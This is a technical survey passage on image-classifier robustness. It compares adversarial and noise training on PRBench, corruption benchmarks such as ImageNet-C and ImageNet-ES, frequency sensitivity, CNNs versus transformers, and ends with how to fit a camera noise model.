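If the two kinds of robustness are so closely linked, training for one should help with the other. *PRBench*, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues (November 2025), tests this on 229 trained models covering seven datasets and ten architectures. Worst-case (adversarial) training searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and trains on the result. Noise training adds a random perturbation instead. On colour images, both methods limited each pixel change to 8/255, or about 0.031.

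The noise tests used 100 random perturbations per image. On colour images, the main tests drew uniform noise with half-widths of 8/255, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12. The tests also used Gaussian noise and Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, at the same nominal levels, but these levels are not equivalent across noise types. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 61.9% of its correct answers under Gaussian noise at 0.08 and 61.7% under uniform noise at 0.1. Such similar results would be expected if the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 and was then clipped to ±0.08, because both kinds of noise would then have a standard deviation of nearly 0.058.

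The table shows results for three CNNs under uniform noise of 0.08. The noise score averages probabilistic robustness over the images that the network classifies correctly without noise. AutoAttack combines strong searches for worst-case changes. The last column is clean accuracy times the noise score, which gives the share of cases where the network is right both before and after the noise is added.

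| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise score | Right before and after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Same, uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Same, Gaussian noise | 93.3% | – | 96.2% | 89.8% |
| Same, worst-case | 83.8% | 46.3% | 97.9% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19: ordinary | 93.1% | 0% | 77.7% | 72.3% |
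| Same, uniform noise | 92.9% | 0% | 89.4% | 83.1% |
| Same, worst-case | 80.4% | 43.0% | 97.7% | 78.6% |
| 50 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18: ordinary | 79.9% | 0% | 93.6% | 74.8% |
| Same, uniform noise | 79.5% | 0% | 95.2% | 75.7% |
| Same, worst-case | 63.3% | 31.8% | 97.2% | 61.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that worst-case training usually also makes a network robust to noise, while noise training gives almost no robustness to worst-case changes. The AutoAttack column clearly shows the second finding, and the square-root effect explains it. For a linear margin on a CIFAR-10 image, with gradient entries of equal size, the worst L-infinity change shifts the margin by 96 times the standard deviation produced by uniform noise of the same half-width. A network can therefore become much more stable under noise and still be highly vulnerable to an attack that searches for the worst change.

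"Free" is an overstatement, because worst-case training lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points in these three networks. Leaving out images that a network already gets wrong makes sense for measuring stability, since a stable wrong answer shouldn't count in the network's favor. But it also means that a network isn't penalized for misclassifying more clean images. In the last column, noise training does better than worst-case training on all three networks, and on the ImageNet classes even ordinary training does better.

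Worst-case training does relatively better when the noise is stronger. At a half-width of 0.12, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 classifies 79.5% of images correctly both before and after noise with worst-case training, 79.6% with Gaussian-noise training and 66.4% with uniform-noise training. This test noise is nearly four times as strong as the training noise, so these results mostly reflect how well each method extrapolates. The Wide ResNet that Ford and colleagues trained for stronger noise was correct on 90.4% of noisy images at a standard deviation of 0.075. PRBench's worst-case-trained Wide ResNet reaches 82.6% on the last column's measure at a slightly lower standard deviation, 0.069. The comparison is rough because the studies used different training recipes, but it suggests that an engineer who expects a known level of noise should train on that noise.

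The MNIST CNN, which was trained and tested with larger limits, shows a reversal like the one Ford and colleagues found. Under the strongest Gaussian noise (level 0.45), its noise score is 90.4% after worst-case training, 92.5% after ordinary training and 99.5% after training with Laplace noise.

A hybrid method in the benchmark searches for harmful perturbations surrounded by the largest region of other errors and trains on them. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it reached 86.4% clean accuracy, 44.0% under AutoAttack and a noise score of 98.1% at 0.08. This is a better balance than standard worst-case training achieved, but each pass through the training data took 160 seconds instead of 30.

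Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods of training for noise. The noise scores support this, but the last column of the table does not.

### When one measure can stand in for the other

Converting a failure rate into a distance works if the margin is nearly linear over the range of the noise and the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel. An analyst can check the first condition by computing −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) at several noise levels. For the toy network, the result is 0.087 at σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, but drops to 0.086 at 0.5, where the ReLUs often switch on or off. A result that changes with σ suggests that the boundary is not flat. A steady result supports the linear approximation but does not rule out a small pocket of errors, so a gradient search is still necessary if someone might choose the perturbation.

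The conversion from failure probability to distance does not hold for correlated noise, even when the margin is perfectly linear. Under brightness noise with standard deviation 0.1, the toy network fails with probability 0.0000003. The formula would convert this to a distance of 0.5, nearly six times the true distance.

Going from worst-case robustness to noise, a certified radius alone is of little use. It covers only noise vectors shorter than the radius, and at σ = 0.1 a noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5, while typical certified radii are well below 1. A Lipschitz constant is more helpful. If K bounds the margin's Lipschitz constant and M is the median margin under Gaussian noise, with M positive, the isoperimetric inequality gives

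failure probability ≤ Φ(−M/(K·σ)).

For the toy network, with M = 0.5, K = 5.745 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.192, which equals the exact failure rate. For ordinary deep CNNs, multiplying the constants of each layer gives a K so loose that the bound is close to one half and therefore useless.

A comparison between networks trained in different ways should include robustness to random noise, robustness to worst-case changes and clean accuracy, because neither robustness measure can safely replace the other. In PRBench, training on uniform noise raised the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's noise score by 14.7 points but left its accuracy under AutoAttack at zero, and on MNIST, training on worst-case changes made a network less robust to strong noise.

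## What the measures predict about performance on real images

The measures above test random noise and small, deliberately chosen changes. Cameras, weather and movement alter images in other ways. Fog and blur change neighbouring pixels together, and sensor noise varies more where the image is brighter. Low light darkens the whole picture, and a moving camera shifts or smears it. Many of these changes are large by any norm but leave the content clear to a person, so a network's score on noise may not predict how well it performs on images altered in these ways.

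The two toy networks from earlier show how badly a ranking can fail. At the usual image, (1, 1, 0.5), both have a margin of 0.5:

| | Original network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under noise of 0.1 | 0.192 | 0.117 |
| Minimal perturbation, L2 norm | 0.087 | 0.119 |
| Margin with every pixel halved | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| Margin with every pixel lowered by 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| Margin after averaging each pixel with its neighbours | 1.33 | 0.23 |

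The second network is better on both measures, but it misclassifies the darker images. Its logit for the wrong class stays at 3.3 while its logit for the correct class falls as the image gets darker, so dimming the image by 14% is enough to cause a misclassification. In the original network, both logits fall by the same proportion, so dimming never changes the classification. Halving every pixel value changes the image by 0.75 in the L2 norm, nearly nine times the original network's minimal perturbation.

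### Corruption benchmarks

The usual test of such changes is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It consists of the ImageNet validation photographs altered by 15 synthetic corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Three are kinds of noise, and the rest are blurs, weather effects and digital changes such as JPEG compression. The networks tested should not have trained on these corruptions.

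For each corruption, the score is the network's error summed over the five severities, divided by AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages these ratios over the 15 corruptions. A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much the corruptions reduce accuracy.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
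| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because its error on clean images is lower. The corruptions reduce its accuracy slightly more than they reduce AlexNet's. A measure that merely tracks clean accuracy will therefore also appear to predict accuracy on corrupted images, so showing that a sensitivity measure predicts it requires accounting for clean accuracy.

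Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Its score is based on how often the predicted class changes, so it is close to a sensitivity measure. When an image gradually changed in scale, a ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Networks that were more stable on these sequences were not always more accurate on ImageNet-C. For example, adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 made it more accurate on corrupted images but less stable on the sequences.

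### Does robustness to noise carry over?

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured both noise robustness and corruption accuracy on the same networks. They added Gaussian noise to each test image and scaled it up until the network misclassified the image, then took the median length of the scaled noise over the test set. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a median of 39.0, or about 0.10 per pixel value.

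They trained the network further on images with added noise. One version used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of each batch. Another used noise from a small generator network, which learned the pixel-by-pixel noise distribution that confused the classifier most. The table also includes a network that Shafahi and colleagues trained on worst-case changes and one trained with AugMix, which mixes several random transformations of each image. The attack changes each pixel by at most 0.001, a quarter of one grey level.

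| ResNet-50 training | Median misclassifying noise | Accuracy under L-infinity attack | Accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 18.1% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 28.1% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 28.6% | 47.7% |
| Worst-case changes | – | 58.5% | 32.0% |
| AugMix | – | – | 50.4% |

Noise training clearly helped with other corruptions, which several earlier studies had failed to find. But the benefit was much smaller than the measure of noise robustness suggests. Going from Gaussian to learned noise raised the median by 83% but accuracy on the non-noise corruptions by only 0.6 points. AugMix did better on those corruptions, even though its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 41%, compared with 58% for the network trained on Gaussian noise.

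Accuracy under attack was an even worse predictor. The network with by far the best score was the least accurate on the other corruptions. Its lower accuracy on clean images (60.5%, compared with about 75% for the ordinary network) explains part of the deficit, but some corruptions hurt it much more than this would explain. In a larger network, worst-case training by Xie and colleagues was associated with a drop in accuracy from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on reduced contrast.

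Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, varied the noise more systematically. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with random perturbations drawn from regions defined by different norms, then measured its average error on nine types of these perturbations and on 15 corruptions that contain no pixel noise. Compared with ordinary training, training on L2 noise cut the error on random perturbations from 53.7% to 35.1%, but the error on the other corruptions barely changed, from 46.2% to 46.4%.

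Across the ordinary network and the 12 that trained on a single type of noise, the correlation between the two errors is −0.15, so the noise score had almost no predictive value. But training on a wide mixture of noise types lowered both errors, to 29.7% and 41.9%. All these networks share one architecture and one data set, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well a noise score would compare different architectures.

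Few studies appear to correlate Jacobian norms, Lipschitz bounds or minimal perturbations with corruption accuracy across many networks. The gradient scores of Rodner and colleagues, which predict how strongly individual images respond to noise, succeeded only against simulated perturbations. The experiments above suggest that a single number for the whole network would predict corruption accuracy poorly, because training can improve accuracy on one corruption and reduce it on another.

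### Sensitivity at different spatial frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains much of this trade-off. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, with broad changes of light and dark at low frequencies and fine detail at high frequencies. Independent pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies, whereas fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low ones. Natural images are also strongest at low frequencies, so a network trained on noise can learn to ignore fine detail and rely more on the coarse parts of the image. This makes it more vulnerable to fog, which alters those parts.

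Their results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 fit this account. The last column is for AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations from which they had removed changes of brightness and contrast:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Worst-case changes | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
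| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average accuracy, 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE, with ordinary training as 100 | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

The last two rows show that worst-case training raises average accuracy by nearly four points but has a worse mCE than ordinary training. The mCE averages ratios of errors, so it gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. On brightened images, worst-case training multiplies the error by 2.6, from 5.1% to 13.0%, which outweighs a larger improvement in percentage points on shot noise. A user who knows how often each corruption occurs can avoid this problem by weighting the error rates by those frequencies.

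To measure sensitivity at each frequency, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time, always with the same L2 norm, and recorded the error rate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of robust training greatly reduced sensitivity at high frequencies and slightly increased it at the lowest. When the researchers added random noise restricted to a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the two robustly trained networks.

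Gradients can provide a similar breakdown with much less computation. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, take the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the image. The transform preserves length, so it divides the squared gradient norm among the frequencies. In the toy networks, the lowest frequency, a uniform change in brightness, accounts for 1% of the squared norm in the original network and 19% in the second. The larger share correctly identifies the second network as the one that fails in dim light, even though its total gradient norm is smaller.

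Frequency is only part of the explanation, because noise can match a real degradation's spectrum and still be a poor substitute for it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies because natural images carry so much of their information there.

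Small details of a benchmark can affect measured accuracy as much as the training method does. ImageNet-C is stored as JPEG files, so its noisy images also contain compression damage. In Rusak and colleagues' tests on those files, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 29% of images with Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues skipped the compression, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 45% correctly. The two networks were trained separately, but their accuracy on clean images was almost the same.

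### From synthetic corruptions to new photographs

A corruption benchmark is only a proxy for conditions outside the laboratory. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested how good a proxy it is, using 204 ImageNet networks and 213 test conditions. Their natural tests, such as ImageNetV2, contain unmodified images. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set.

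Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of clean accuracy. Suppose one network drops from 80% to 75% on the new photographs and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but its accuracy fell much further. Using 78 ordinary networks, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones. A network's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new photographs minus the predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

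Among the other networks, effective robustness on synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and the correlation for worst-case attacks was −0.05. But clean accuracy predicted the ordinary networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

These low correlations are limited evidence against the measures. Few networks had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict. ImageNetV2 also tests a change in the choice of photographs, not noise, blur or bad weather, so there is no obvious reason a noise measure should predict performance on it.

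Video is closer to the conditions that a sensitivity measure describes. In one test, Taori and colleagues scored each network on its worst frame among the neighbours of a chosen video frame, which all look similar to a person. Networks trained on worst-case changes scored an average of 6.7 points higher than predicted from their clean accuracy. This extra stability did not make up for their lost accuracy, as they were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frame than comparable ordinary ResNet-50 networks.

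A more recent comparison is more favourable to synthetic tests. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They compared each network's performance on synthetic corruptions with its performance on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow:

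| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The weak result for night images is unsurprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The correlations do not control for performance on clean images, so some of the agreement may just reflect that better networks do better on all kinds of images. The correlations are useful for choosing a network, but they don't contradict Taori and colleagues' result.

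A benchmark designer can also choose corruptions by how well they predict natural robustness. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) presents a method for choosing them and reports selections that predict it better than existing benchmarks do.

### Tests with a real camera

The ImageNet-ES data set contains images degraded by a camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the room lights on or off and three camera settings varied. Raising the ISO, slowing the shutter and widening the aperture all brighten the image, but a higher ISO can add noise, a slower shutter blurs movement, and a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus.

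These are the results for five networks that had all trained on the same 1,000-class ImageNet data. SwinV2 is a vision transformer, a type of network that relates image patches to each other through self-attention, and the other three are CNNs:

| Network | Parameters | Original images | Automatic exposure | All manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% |
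| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 million | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| SwinV2-T | 28 million | 90.7% | 54.2% | 63.1% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Accuracy on the original images was a poor guide to accuracy under automatic exposure, as the gap between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 grew from two points to 30. Camera settings affected accuracy more than the choice of network did. ResNet-50 reached 80.1% with the best manual setting, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the setting using the test images. Some of the images that the networks classified best were so light that people found them hard to recognise.

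Baek and colleagues also tested whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to the captured photographs. Adding AugMix and a second strong augmentation method to a ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on the photographs fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. A drop that small on 1,000 underlying images may be chance, but the photographs clearly showed no gain comparable to the one on ImageNet-C.

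Replacing half the training images with captured ones worked better. Without the other augmentations, it raised accuracy on the captured test photographs from 49.6% to 55.8%. The training and test photographs came from the same studio, so the gain could be smaller with another camera.

A screen emits light, unlike most objects, and a flat picture casts no shadows. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a follow-up data set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, that partly addresses these problems by photographing printed images under six kinds of lighting. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), which introduced the data set, notes that earlier work relied on simulated cameras, whose results generalised poorly to real conditions.

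### CNNs and vision transformers

Evidence is mixed for the common claim that transformers are more robust than CNNs. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, reports that early claims often came from comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs. It also reports that transformers are especially vulnerable to subtle changes in phase, which is the position of the waves that make up an image.

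The review reports that transformers reached 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, while comparable CNNs reached 6.5%. This gap probably overstates the transformers' advantage, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The CNNs in the comparison were also ResNet-type networks and were likely to share some of its mistakes.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) scores networks by how much they rely on robust image features, which are mostly low-frequency. Transformers generally scored higher than CNNs, but according to the paper, the best CNNs, such as EfficientNet, can achieve comparable error rates on robustness benchmarks. The number of parameters did not correlate with the score. The ImageNet-ES results are consistent with this, since the small EfficientNet-B3 did slightly better than a transformer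 seven times its size.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, all trained on the same data. In its driving scenario, the version with a ResNet-101 had a corruption error 27% higher than the version with ViT-L/14, a large transformer, but its predictions changed slightly less often under small perturbations. Ranking the two by stability would therefore have favoured the version that made more mistakes on corrupted images.

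Stability predicted accuracy much better within a single network than across networks. The correlation between accuracy and the probability of a changed label was −0.85 for the ResNet-101 version and −0.82 for a ResNet-50 version. An engineer without labelled images could therefore use label changes to find the conditions that a given network handles badly, though they are a poor basis for comparing networks.

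### Medical images

The six types of perturbation in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of colorectal tissue are synthetic. The researchers adapted them from general computer vision rather than recording them on clinical equipment.

The study compared the probabilistic robustness of two CNNs, of which ResNet-50 was the more accurate on clean images:

| Perturbation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
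| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Brighter | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Darker | 76.8% | 77.0% |

The more accurate network was clearly more robust to defocus and brightening but no better under the other three changes. Developers can use these results to decide which degradations to investigate first. The results don't show how often the network would fail on a particular hospital's slides, because that depends on how often and how severely the hospital's scanner blurs or overexposes images.

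### Building a noise model for a particular camera

A hospital, or anyone else with a fixed camera, can measure its noise directly. The usual model has two parts. Light arrives as separate photons, which produces shot noise with a variance proportional to the signal. The electronics add read noise, whose variance does not depend on the signal. Together they give

noise variance = a × signal + b.

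An engineer can fit and use the model as follows:

1. Save raw files, which contain the sensor values before the camera processes them. Take some with the lens covered, and subtract their average from all the others.
2. Photograph an evenly lit grey surface twice at each of about ten light levels. At each level, half the variance of the difference between the two frames is the noise variance. Subtracting one frame from the other removes uneven lighting and fixed differences between pixels.
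3. Fit a straight line to the variances, leaving out overexposed frames. Repeat for every ISO setting in use.
4. Average many frames to measure the fixed differences between pixels, which the line does not include.
5. Add simulated noise to clean raw images, then apply the camera's own processing. For clean images, average many frames of a scene that does not move.

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.0003 at a signal of 0.1 and 0.0011 at 0.5. The line through these points has slope a = 0.002 and intercept b = 0.0001, so the model predicts a variance of 0.0007 at a signal of 0.3. If the variance measured there is very different, the straight line is wrong, perhaps because the camera has already processed its "raw" files.

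Shot noise is stronger on brighter pixels, which can change the failure rate. In the original toy network, replacing Gaussian noise of 0.1 with shot noise of the same average variance raises the failure rate from 19.2% to 21.2%, because the network is most sensitive to the two bright pixels.

The camera's processing can matter much more. Cameras fill in missing colours from neighbouring pixels and often smooth the result, which correlates the noise. If the noise in neighbouring pixels of the toy example has a correlation of 0.5 and each pixel's noise still has a standard deviation of 0.1, the failure rate drops to 8.3%. The tone curve that prepares an image for display also brightens dark areas and amplifies their noise. With a typical curve (an exponent of 1/2.2), the same raw noise ends up 3.5 times as strong at a signal of 0.05 as at 0.5. Adding independent noise of equal strength to every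 pixel of a finished JPEG reproduces neither the correlation nor the stronger noise in dark areas.

Validation needs new photographs, preferably of many scenes and at settings not used in the fit. The engineer photographs each scene repeatedly, simulates the same number of noisy copies from its clean average, and compares the two sets on noise variance at each brightness, correlation between neighbouring pixels, and the network's failure rate. The failure rates can differ even when the variance and correlation match, as the experiment with artificial fog noise showed. With 1,000 independent captured images, 1,000 simulated ones and a failure rate near 0.19, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rate is about ±0.035. With only a few scenes, the interval is much wider.

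A noise model leaves out blur, bad exposure, incorrect colours and lens distortion, which can occur together in one image. Rodner and colleagues found that adding pepper noise to moderate brightness noise lowered AlexNet's accuracy on bird photographs by almost 12 points, to 48.5%. Testing each degradation separately would miss such combinations, but a modest set of photographs covering the lighting, movement and camera settings expected in use will include some of them.

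The engineer can use the same photographs to test whether a sensitivity measure is useful for the job. The engineer computes the measure for every candidate network and checks whether it ranks them in the same order as their accuracy on the photographs, comparing networks of similar clean accuracy where possible. If the rankings disagree, the engineer should choose by accuracy on the photographs.
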